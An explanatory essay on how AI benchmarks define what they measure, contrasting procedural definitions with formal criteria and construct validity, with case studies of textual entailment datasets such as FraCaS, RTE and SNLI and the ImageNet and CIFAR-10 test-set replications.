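# Defining AI benchmarks by procedure or by formal criterion: replication and rigour

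## Two ways to say what a benchmark measures

An AI benchmark is a standard test, usually a fixed collection of problems with agreed answers, that researchers use to compare models. Benchmark scores appear in research papers, companies' announcements of new models, and arguments about how capable or safe those models are. To interpret a score of 80% on a test of "reasoning", a reader needs to know what the test's builders counted as reasoning. Some builders explain what their test measures by describing how they made it, while others state an exact condition that anything counted under the concept must meet.

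### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has a set of problems, called items, and a scoring rule. Each item has a label, which is the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. Researchers call the labels the ground truth, although they can be wrong. The scoring rule turns a model's responses into a number. People then make a claim about the model based on that number.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use a similar breakdown and illustrate it with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. The concept under test is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the stored answer. They judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when people use the results to make claims about logical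 reasoning in general. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the concept the test is named after, so the same score can have high validity for a modest claim but low validity for a more ambitious one.

Some scores come from probes rather than written answers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing its output, to detect some property such as whether a statement is true. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

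### Recipe and condition

Suppose a team wants to test whether a model can recognise prime numbers. The team draws 500 whole numbers at random from those below 1,000 and asks five people to mark each one as prime or not prime. It keeps the numbers on which at least four people agree and uses the majority's answer as the label. If the team says nothing more about what "prime" means in its test, it has given a procedural definition, which defines what a benchmark measures only by the steps for building and scoring it.

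The alternative is a formal criterion, an exact and usually mathematical condition that determines whether something falls under a concept, regardless of how the test was made. For example, a prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only positive divisors are 1 and itself.

For example, 91 looks prime, and four out of five hurried annotators might well label it prime, but it equals 7 times 13. Under the formal criterion, the label is a mistake that anyone with a calculator can find. If the procedure alone defines the benchmark, the label can't be wrong, because it followed from the steps. The benchmark then measures agreement with the five annotators, and a model that correctly answers that 91 is not prime loses a point.

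A formal criterion also leaves open which items to include. In a benchmark on identifying prime numbers, one team could ask only about numbers below 100 and another only about numbers with twelve digits. Every label in both tests could be right, and the same model might still do very well on the first and badly on the second. A benchmark with a formal criterion therefore still needs a procedure for choosing items, but the criterion provides a standard outside that procedure for checking the labels.

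Procedural generation means making test items with a program, which doesn't determine how the benchmark defines its concept. If a program drew the numbers but the five annotators labelled them, the test would still rest on a procedural definition. If the program also tried every possible divisor, its labels would be correct because they satisfied the formal criterion, not because a computer produced them.

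### Four levels between a word and a number

Most concepts that people want to test are less tidy than primality. To describe what happens between a vague word and a number, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted a scheme that Adcock and Collier had published in 2001 for the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things like democracy and ideology. It has four levels:

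- The background concept is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to a word.
- The systematised concept is the explicit definition that the builders choose from that spread before they build a test.
- The measurement instrument is the working apparatus, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules and methods of adding up.
- The measurements are the numbers that come out.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematise it, the builders might pick three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and then search the research literature for language patterns that mark demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They would then define the amount of demeaning text in an output as the total number of times these patterns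 occur. These steps only define what to count. The instrument covers who does the counting, with what training and from what guidelines.

Separating a benchmark's definition from the instrument that applies it makes it easier to locate a fault. If the list of patterns omits common slurs, the definition is at fault, and more careful annotation won't fix it. A bug that drops one of the counts from the total is a fault in the instrument, so the definition can stand. When human annotators and a classifier look for the same listed patterns but get different totals, at least one of them must be miscounting. If two tests use different definitions, we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the definitions or the instruments caused it.

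A purely procedural definition goes from the word to the instrument without a systematised concept in between. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often appear to work this way. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests of stereotyping in language models, begin with broad definitions of a stereotype and then move to material from crowdworkers. The definitions leave open whether a generalisation about a group is still a stereotype if it is true, so each crowdworker had to decide alone, and different workers may have decided differently. Systematising the concept would have made such choices public. Without that step, they remain implicit in the instrument, where people other than its builders can hardly examine them.

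Wallach and colleagues find some systematisation in maths benchmarks, whose descriptions indicate whether the score reflects correct final answers or correct reasoning steps, though they consider the work incomplete. At the other extreme, some concepts entered the research literature with almost no definition, such as latent knowledge, which is roughly what a model knows but may not report.

A systematised concept can be explicit without being a formal criterion. The counting rule for demeaning text is explicit, but someone still has to judge whether a given sentence equates a group with an animal. A formal criterion, the strictest kind of systematised concept, leaves no such judgement to make. Strictness has limits, though, as another of their examples shows. Models tend to regurgitate training data word for word or nearly so, and a formal criterion for this has to settle whether a translation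 counts as nearly verbatim and whether a copied passage must be, say, 30 tokens long (the word fragments that models process) or 50. Either cut-off would give an exact condition, but that wouldn't make it the right one for a copyright dispute, and the choice between them changes what the resulting figure means.

### Operationism and its trouble with second rulers

A benchmark's builder might reply that the missing level is no loss, because the steps are public and anyone can check them. The builder could define what the test measures by those steps alone and stop arguing about what reasoning really is.

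Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, took a position close to this in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he had practical reasons. His laboratory created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Existing gauges failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones and ask what "pressure" meant where nobody had a way to measure it. He had also learned from Einstein, who showed that physicists had been describing two distant events as simultaneous without ever specifying an operation for checking it. Bridgman concluded in general that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a doctrine philosophers call operationism or operationalism.

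Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the moon by timing a round trip of light. Bridgman considered these two sets of operations and so, strictly, two concepts that should have separate names. He let scientists keep the single word "length" for convenience, provided that the two methods agreed within experimental error wherever both could be used. Psychologists took up the idea with some enthusiasm. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger in his experiments as the time since the animal last ate.

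L. J. Russell raised an objection to the doctrine in a 1928 review of Bridgman's book, and Green, in *Operationism again*, still considers it decisive. If measuring with a ruler and measuring by triangulation define different concepts, then so do measurements with two different rulers, by two different people, or by one person with one ruler on two occasions. Every act of measurement would define its own concept, so no two results could agree or disagree.

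A defender can answer that an operation is a type of action, which many people can perform with many rulers. But then someone has to decide which differences between two performances matter, and the list of steps is not enough to decide this. When Bridgman wrote about measuring a moving streetcar, he wondered whether it would matter how the observer jumped aboard or what the measuring stick was made of, and he left these questions to experiment. Similarly, a team that rebuilds a benchmark has the published steps but must guess which unpublished details affected the scores.

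Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, later objected that operationism would multiply concepts of length and temperature without end, while science aims at a simple and unified account. Donald Gillies pointed out that under strict operationism nobody can sensibly ask whether a method of measurement is valid, because it is valid by definition. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence went too far when taken out of context.

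Some psychologists hoped to defend the idea by using several operations and checking whether they agreed. Green replies that agreement matters only if there is a concept, separate from the operations, for them to agree about. A thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly may both read 37, but we can't conclude anything from the match.

The doctrine has an awkward consequence for benchmarks. ImageNet's builders specified this large collection of labelled photographs by a procedure. If that procedure were the whole meaning of the test, a second team that followed it with new photographs and got different scores would have measured a new concept without contradicting the original results. Yet researchers treat such a difference as a finding, which makes sense only if both collections are meant to measure the same thing. Bridgman's practical rule holds up better than his theory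 of meaning. It allows two procedures to share a name as long as their numbers agree where both apply, which researchers can check.

### Construct validity as an alternative

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described another way to give a test meaning. They faced a practical problem because a committee of the American Psychological Association had to decide what evidence publishers should gather before releasing a test, and many tests had no accepted standard to be checked against. They noted that a researcher interested in hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept hours since feeding as equivalent to it, because two animals that last ate at the same time may have used very different amounts of energy.

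Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a concept gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws link the concept to things people can observe, and others link it to other concepts. Together, the laws form what they called a nomological network (from the Greek for "law"). On their view, researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking whether the scores match them.

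In their illustration, a test called X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That figure alone describes only how X relates to sweating. A psychologist might claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition. Further studies would help to decide between the two. In the example, X correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

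This approach also deals with the second ruler. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, two different operations measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same concept. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of the temperature of a gas in a room, although no instrument could measure both, because one theory covers the two cases. A test can also become more trusted than the standard that first justified it. People originally trusted the thermometer because it roughly matched what felt hot. It later proved more regular than touch and fitted into a theory of heat, so people no longer correct its readings by touch.

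Unlike a formal criterion, construct validity does not require an exact definition. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's networks of laws were sketchy and its concepts therefore loose. They wrote that people would be able to say precisely what anxiety is only once they knew all the laws involving it. A benchmark can therefore lack a formal criterion and still have value. But construct validity does require evidence from outside the test, which an exact definition cannot supply on its own, and builders must state their theory clearly enough for others to reject it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test works will persuade the first that it does not. A benchmark for "reasoning" or "honesty" can run into the same problem. The approach is weak when the network is very thin, because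 almost any result can then fit it, and the network is still thin for many properties of language models.

### Two teams, one set of rules

Some tests need less theory. A spelling test for eight-year-olds may aim only to cover the words that schools teach at that age. The builder defines a universe of possible items and samples from it. Cronbach returned to this approach in a 1971 chapter on test validation, where he wrote that the issue is whether the tasks are "truly representative of the specified universe" (quoted in Fitzpatrick, *The Meaning of Content Validity*). Test builders usually ask experts to review the items and judge whether they are representative.

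Cronbach also proposed a harder check, the duplicate-construction experiment. Two equally competent teams independently build a test each, using the same definition of the content and the same rules for sampling and reviewing items. The same people then take both tests. If the definition and rules are complete, the tests should be interchangeable, and each person's two scores should differ only because of chance in which items the teams drew. A larger gap means that something outside the written rules, perhaps one team's habits or taste, shaped the result.

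To replicate a benchmark's test set, researchers build new items by the original procedure and compare models' scores on the new and old items. Rerunning a model on the old items is called reproduction. It can expose a faulty calculation but cannot show whether the written rules for building items are complete.

How large a gap should cause concern? Suppose a model would answer a share p of all the items in the universe correctly, and each team draws n items at random. The model's accuracy on one test then varies by chance with a variance of p(1−p)/n. For two independent tests the variances add up, so the standard error of the difference between the two accuracies, which is the typical size of a chance gap, is

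√(2p(1−p)/n)

For a model with p = 0.8 and two tests of 1,000 items each, the standard error of the gap between the scores is √(0.32/1,000), or about 1.8 percentage points. If the scores differed only by chance, the gap would be within about 3.5 points 19 times out of 20. A gap of two points is therefore consistent with chance, but a gap of ten needs an explanation. With 200 items per test the standard error is 4 points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.6.

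The formula assumes that the items are independent draws. If twenty questions all concern one passage of text, they carry less information than twenty unrelated questions, and the true error is larger than the formula gives. When several models show a gap between their scores on the same two tests, those gaps are not independent evidence either, because one unlucky draw of hard items lowers all the models' scores.

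Passing the experiment would show that the rules are complete enough for another team to follow, but not that the test measures what its name claims. Two teams that used the recipe for primes could both wrongly list 91 as prime, and their scores would still agree. Fitzpatrick makes a related distinction when she argues that judgements about how well the items cover a domain are not evidence about what the scores mean, and that people should call this coverage "content representativeness" instead of validity. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the concept lacked an exact definition. Primality has one, but two teams would still get very different scores if their rules didn't specify the size of the numbers.

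### How often builders define what they test

Bean and colleagues counted how common definitions are among benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed these to 2,189 by searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these for relevance and left 522, which 29 expert reviewers checked by hand. The reviewers kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

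Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one; their example is "harmlessness". The results section makes clear that the 47.8% is a share of the definitions, although the reviewers' recommendations at one point apply it to benchmarks in general. These figures imply that about 41% of the articles had a widely agreed definition, about 37% had a contested one, and about 22% had none.

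These percentages are less precise than the decimals suggest. In most cases one main reviewer coded each article, and when two people independently coded a sample of 46, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A sentence of ordinary prose can count as a definition in the review, so at most 78.2% of the articles have a formal criterion, and the true share is probably much lower.

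Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to state which meaning they intend when a term has several. When nobody agrees on a definition, they suggest at least saying what the term excludes, for instance by specifying that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. That would give builders something at the second of Wallach's levels, even if it falls well short of an exact condition.

They also found that only 17.1% of the articles used random sampling for any of their items, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The formula above is therefore at best a rough guide for most of these benchmarks. A second team trying to replicate one could not simply draw new items from the same universe. It would have to know what choices the first team made and repeat them.

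## Textual entailment: a task defined by what people would infer

Textual entailment is the relation between a text and a statement that follows from it. Researchers test language systems on it by giving them a premise and a hypothesis and asking whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. In 2005, the organisers of a series of public challenges chose to define the task by what readers would infer, although linguists already had a formal criterion for "follows from".

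### FraCaS: problems from formal semantics

The criterion comes from formal semantics, which uses logic to describe the meanings of sentences. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, quotes a version in which sentence A entails sentence B if B is true "in all models in which the interpretation of A is true". Here, a model is a possible state of affairs, not an AI system. A single situation in which A is true and B is false is enough to refute a claim of entailment.

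FraCaS (A Framework for Computational Semantics), a European research project that ran from December 1993 to January 1996, built a set of test problems in this tradition. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) proposed giving a system a text T and a claim S. The system is then "asked to determine whether S follows from T". They grouped the problems under nine topics, including plurals, comparatives and quantifiers (words such as "some", "every" and "no").

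For quantifiers, they printed a logical pattern above each group of problems. One pattern says that if Q As are Bs, and all Bs are Cs, then Q As are Cs. Let A be the delegates, B the people who finished a report on time, and C the people who finished it at all. If Q is "some", the pattern holds, because at least one delegate is in B and everyone in B is also in C. If Q is "no", the pattern fails, because some delegates may have finished late. So "No delegate finished the report on time" doesn't tell us whether any delegate finished it, and the listed answer is "Don't know".

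A system may use only the information in a problem's premises, unless the problem specifies otherwise. When an answer depends on Sweden being part of Scandinavia, the problem includes that fact as a separate premise.

A reader can use an outside standard like this to catch mistakes, as with 91 on the list of primes. In one problem, the premises are that residents of western countries can travel freely within Europe, and that all residents of major western countries are residents of western countries. The question is whether residents of major western countries have the right to live in Europe, and the printed answer is "Yes", even though the premises concern only travel. In other problems, Cooper and colleagues answer "Don't know" when the question moves from free travel to the right to live in Europe. The question's wording is probably a copying error, since the questions in the three preceding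 problems are about travel.

People still had to use judgement to apply the criterion. In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney converted the suite into a machine-readable file and counted 346 problems, 41 of which had an answer other than "Yes", "No" or "Don't know". For example, one problem has the premise that few great tenors are poor. The question is whether there are great tenors who are poor, and the printed answer is "Not many". Before applying the criterion, someone has to decide whether the meaning of "few" guarantees at least one. MacCartney used his own judgement to give such problems a standard label.

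Cooper and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. First, no program can work out in every case that a claim does not follow, because first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is undecidable and natural language can express at least as much. An exact condition therefore doesn't guarantee a method for checking it. Second, their list omits most patterns of inference and leaves open what a test based on it should look like, so a second team would have to decide for itself which problems to write.

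### What a typical reader would infer

In *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006) complained that researchers who worked on meaning for practical applications, unlike those who worked on syntax, had no clear, generic task in common. To provide one, they organised the first Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, which ended in a workshop in Southampton in April 2005. Under their definition, a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true".

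PASCAL, the European research network behind the challenges, called this an "operational definition" in its invitation to the second round, and added that the definition assumes a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. The US standards institute NIST ran the 2011 round, and its *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) still gave the same wording as the standard definition.

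An item from the first challenge shows how far this departs from the linguists' criterion. The premise is that Kessler's team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries, and the hypothesis is that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults in 14 countries. If the team interviewed a thousand people twice, the premise is true and the hypothesis is false, so the premise does not strictly entail the hypothesis. Most readers would draw the conclusion anyway, and the item is labelled "entailed". Under the guidelines, annotators were to require full entailment in principle but accept inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)".

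The definition is explicit enough to be a systematised concept, but it is not a formal criterion because "typically" and "most likely" have no thresholds. It also differs from a pure procedure, because a label is wrong under the definition if three annotators accept an inference that most people would reject. However, the only way to discover such an error is to ask more people.

It is also unclear how much background knowledge a reader may use. In an item from the third challenge, the premise calls Boris Becker a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the hypothesis calls him a Wimbledon champion. The label is "not entailed", although many readers know that Becker won Wimbledon and would judge the hypothesis true. These readers arguably remember the fact rather than infer it from the text, but they also have to remember facts when they use the background knowledge that the definition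 allows. The definition doesn't specify how to distinguish this permitted knowledge from independent knowledge of the answer.

The later rounds came close to replicating the test set. Poliak reports that MacCartney ran a simple word-matching model on three of them in a 2009 thesis and found the second roughly 4% easier than the first and the third roughly 9% easier. Each dataset had fewer than a thousand examples, so for a model with accuracy near 60%, the difference between two independent tests has a standard error of at least 2.2 percentage points. Chance could explain the gap of 4 but is unlikely to explain the gap of 9. This wasn't a clean replication, because the organisers varied the guidelines and the sources of the text, but tests of different difficulty still fit the same one-sentence definition.

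### The dispute over circumscribing the task

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to the new task almost at once, in *Local Textual Inference: Can it be Defined or Circumscribed?* (2005). They wanted test builders to mark off the kinds of inference that counted. Their case has three premises:

- Readers draw conclusions on different grounds. Some conclusions are entailments in the strict sense. Others are conventional implicatures, which come with particular words, as "even Smith signed" suggests that Smith was an unlikely signatory. Conversational implicatures depend on assuming that the speaker is cooperative, as when "some of the tenors are Italian" suggests that not all are. Still others need knowledge of the world.
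- A language system is answerable for what the language conveys, but not for knowing what goes on in the world.
- If a test mixes these grounds, its score does not reveal which kinds of inference a system can make.

Christopher Manning defended the use of ordinary judgement in 2006. He argued that applications need the conclusions a person would draw, whatever those conclusions rest on, that ordinary readers can recognise them without training in linguistics, and that the line between language and world knowledge is hard to draw. *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), the abstract of a talk, describes the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would", with whatever common sense the text requires. The two sides were close on terminology. Zaenen and colleagues preferred "textual inference" to "entailment", and Poliak cites Manning for the complaint that the task had strayed too far from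 what linguists mean by entailment.

Whether a system should be tested on world knowledge depends on what people want the test for, so evidence can't settle the question. In *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, Clark (2018) disagreed with Zaenen and colleagues, holding that an intelligent system should ultimately have and use such knowledge. He analysed what a system would have to know to make the inferences in about 20 items from the fifth challenge. He chose mostly items that needed world knowledge and that his own system had got wrong, so his analysis can't be used to estimate how common such items are.

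Later work favours Zaenen and colleagues' premise about mixed scores. Poliak quotes researchers who complained in 2017 that competing for the highest score did not reveal which properties of language the better system captured. Ellie Pavlick wrote the same year that there was little evidence that systems built for RTE had the kind of knowledge FraCaS tests. Researchers then built separate datasets for negation, presupposition, implicature, numerical reasoning and other phenomena. Poliak and collaborators converted 13 existing datasets into over half a million examples covering seven phenomena. These collections let researchers report results by type of inference, much as Zaenen and colleagues had asked. They do not refute Manning, since a builder can keep a mixed test for applications and add separate ones for diagnosis.

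Manning's claim that ordinary readers can judge entailment without a theory was tested on a larger scale when researchers began collecting labels from thousands of crowdworkers.

### One boat or two

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset. It has 570,152 sentence pairs and three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. The paper uses the sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" to illustrate a difficulty in assigning these labels.

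If the sentences report separate events, both could be true, and the label should be neutral. If they report the same sinking, they can't both be true, and the label should be contradiction. The linguists' criterion doesn't settle which label is right, because it applies to sentences that have already been interpreted, and the dispute is over how to interpret them.

Bowman and colleagues show that choosing one assumption for every pair has awkward results either way. If annotators never assume that the two sentences describe the same event, they will find contradictions only between sweeping universal statements. If they always assume it, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because a single event can't be both.

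Their solution was to show each crowdworker the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, with instructions to write three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. A worker who reads that two dogs are running through a field can write "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false caption, because both captions describe the same photo and the dogs can't be running and sitting at once. By the same rule, the boat pair is a contradiction. The sandwich problem hardly arises, since workers were writing captions for a particular scene.

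Bowman and colleagues say that this greatly reduced the difficulty but did not eliminate it. The rule is a convention for making labels consistent and does not follow from what the sentences mean. Another team could tell its workers that the two sentences came from separate news reports, and could then reasonably label the pair about boats neutral. A replication that kept the three label names but changed the photo instructions could therefore produce different labels for some pairs without anyone making a mistake.

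To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs. Counting the label from the worker who wrote the hypothesis, each pair had five labels, and a label chosen by at least three workers became the official one. About 98% of pairs received an official label, and 58.3% were unanimous. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

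These figures support Manning up to a point, since people with no linguistic theory mostly agreed. But the people standing in for the "typical human" were a fairly select group, because Bowman and colleagues restricted the checking to about 30 trusted workers after finding some random guessing in an early batch. They also excluded the roughly 2% of pairs without a majority from their experiments, so their accuracy figures cover only pairs for which the procedure produced an answer.

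The photo rule might have worked only for simple scenes. Williams and colleagues extended the approach to other genres, such as government documents, in the MultiNLI dataset. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), they doubted that anyone could write explicit rules for when two sentences describe the same event that untrained annotators would easily understand. To their surprise, the lack of such rules caused no major problem. Annotators seemed to settle on one definition of the task and apply it across genres. This consistency is better evidence for Manning's premise than SNLI alone, though people can agree on a convention without agreeing on what strictly follows from a sentence.

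### Labels predicted from half the pair

Agreement on labels did not ensure that a system had to compare the two sentences. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested this in 2018 by giving a classifier only the hypotheses. Without the premise, nobody can tell whether "A woman is sleeping" is entailed, so a classifier should do no better than one that always guesses the most common label. Poliak reports that a model given only the hypothesis beat that baseline on SNLI by 100%. The three labels are almost equally common, so the baseline is about one third and the model must have labelled about two thirds of the pairs correctly.

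Researchers use the term "annotation artefacts" for the clues that make this possible. These are patterns that come from how people wrote the items, not from the relation under test. The examples in the instructions suggest how such patterns could arise. The sample true caption is very general ("There are animals outdoors"), while the sample possible caption adds a purpose, with puppies running "to catch a stick". Thousands of workers each wrote all three kinds of sentence, and they could easily have fallen into similar habits.

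Bowman and colleagues trained a classifier that saw both sentences, and it scored 78.2% on SNLI's test pairs. If a system can get about 67% from the hypothesis alone, the premise may have contributed only about 11 points. This comparison is rough because the two classifiers differ, but it shows that 78.2% can't be taken as a measure of inference.

The labels may all be correct. The fault lies in how the workers produced the hypotheses, so a stricter definition of entailment would not have prevented it. Generating hypotheses by a fixed procedure does not remove the risk either. Poliak describes a dataset in which researchers made false hypotheses automatically, by replacing one word with another that crowdworkers had rejected as a paraphrase. Some of the replacements were a different part of speech from the original, and a system could use this mismatch to reject a hypothesis without understanding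 either word. Running a classifier on the hypotheses alone is an easy check, and it works under any definition of entailment.

### Disagreement as part of the answer

A majority vote hides disagreement about a pair. SNLI includes the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three workers chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the official label is neutral. More than 40% of the checked pairs had at least one dissenting vote. Some of the dissenting votes were surely careless, but Bowman and colleagues thought the disagreement also reflected real uncertainty about what follows from everyday language.

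Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski took up this question in 2019. As Poliak describes their argument, people can validly disagree about an inference, and a single label discards that information. They proposed testing whether a system predicts the whole distribution of human answers, for instance by using cross-entropy. If p is the share of people who chose each label and q is the probability that a system gives to it, the cross-entropy is

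−Σ p ln q

where the sum runs over the labels and a lower value is better. For the woman with the umbrella, the human shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A system that gives neutral a probability of 0.98 and the other two labels 0.01 each has a cross-entropy of about 1.85. One that matches the human shares has about 0.95. Both systems choose neutral, so ordinary accuracy gives them equal credit.

Estimating how people's labels are distributed takes more annotators than finding the majority label. If three of five annotators choose neutral, the estimated share is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.22, so the true share of people who would choose neutral could plausibly be anything from a fifth to nearly all. SNLI's five votes per pair are usually enough to choose a label, but they give only a rough estimate of how divided people are about that pair.

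In 2020, Tongfei Chen and colleagues proposed another change, which was to label each pair on a continuous scale for how likely the hypothesis is, given the premise. The two proposals address different words in the 2005 definition. "Typically" concerns how many readers would draw the inference, and "most likely" concerns how confident each reader would be. If three of five people label a pair as entailed, 60% of readers may be certain of the conclusion, or every reader may find it about 60% likely and have to pick a label. A majority vote doesn't distinguish these cases. To distinguish them, a benchmark builder has to ask several people for a probability and keep each answer.

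## ImageNet and GSM8K: building the test set again

Crowdworkers' votes also decided which pictures went into ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition in the 2010s. Its builders published most of their steps but did not exactly define many of the things in the pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the same steps to build a second test set, and every model they tried scored lower on it. Their study came about as close as anyone had to Cronbach's duplicate-construction experiment, although the second team worked years after the first.

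### The ImageNet recipe

ImageNet has more than 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes. The builders took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and gives each set a short definition. They entered each class's synonyms into image search engines. When a class needed more pictures, they added a word from its parent class to the query or translated the query into languages such as Chinese and Spanish.

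Many of the results had little to do with the query, so the builders hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a grid of candidate images for one class and was asked to select those that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered, but to leave out drawings and paintings. An image entered the dataset if enough workers selected it, with a different threshold for each class. Over 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

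Most researchers use a smaller version of ImageNet from the 2012 competition, with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. They usually report accuracy on its validation set of 50,000 other images, so Recht and colleagues tried to copy that set. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a model's first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the model's five best guesses.

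WordNet's definitions make ImageNet slightly more than a pure procedure, but they don't settle hard cases. The English foxhound is defined as "an English breed slightly larger than the American foxhounds", which is hard to judge from a photograph of one dog. Workers in the 2019 study often confused the class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, with fingernails. Many photographs also show several things, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), an analysis of what machine-learning tests measure, cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. In its example, a photograph shows a dog sitting on a street. A model could plausibly guess two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, and still get no credit because the stored label is something else.

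### Details missing from the published steps

Recht and colleagues took their new images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all of the validation set. They chose pictures from the year after the 2012 release and extended the range for classes that ran short. Pictures from the same years as the originals would have avoided any change in what people photograph, but ImageNet might already contain the best of them. They also sorted the search results by upload date, because Flickr's "relevance" ordering might have relied on models trained on ImageNet. This gave them 208,145 candidates.

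At least ten workers then judged each candidate, in grids of 48 images as in the original project. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it as an example of its class. The published procedure was incomplete from this point, because the ImageNet papers don't list the agreement threshold for each class. A doctoral thesis by Jia Deng, who helped build ImageNet, describes the algorithm that set the thresholds but omits details such as how many images the algorithm used. Even with the thresholds, nobody could have reassembled the workers of 2010 to 2012, and different workers might have been stricter or more lenient.

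Recht and colleagues mixed original validation images into the grids to see how often their own workers selected them. For each class, they sorted the original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that band.

Finally, they checked the whole set by eye and replaced unsuitable pictures over 33 rounds. In one round, about half the pictures of great white sharks showed museum models or statues, which were less common in the original set, so they replaced some with pictures of live sharks. Another team might reasonably have left the statues in. The replacements raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, so they can't have caused the fall in scores.

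The team also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The original builders had paid students to pick suitable images from a larger collection organised by keyword. In the remake, one author played the student and another the researcher who checked the student's choices. They also closely matched the original mix of keywords. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper on the remake, reports that pictures filed under "stealth bomber" make up 0.94% of the new set and 0.92% of the original. Stealth bombers are the most common kind of airplane in the class, which a team that knew only the class name would hardly have guessed.

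### Lower scores in nearly the same order

On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, between the winning scores of the 2013 and 2014 competitions. Recht and colleagues equated the loss with about five years of progress. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and the best model lost the least, dropping from 98.4% to 95.5%.

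Chance can't explain drops of this size. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images and the original has 50,000. For a model with about 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is √(0.16/50,000 + 0.16/10,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. A fall of 11 points is therefore about 25 standard errors. The new CIFAR-10 set has only 2,000 images, but even the best model's drop of 2.9 points is about six standard errors.

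The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both ImageNet sets, and most of the other models that Recht and colleagues highlight moved by no more than a place or two. A straight line also predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

For example, a model called ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original set. The line predicts a score of 66.7% on the new set, and the model's actual score was 67.0%.

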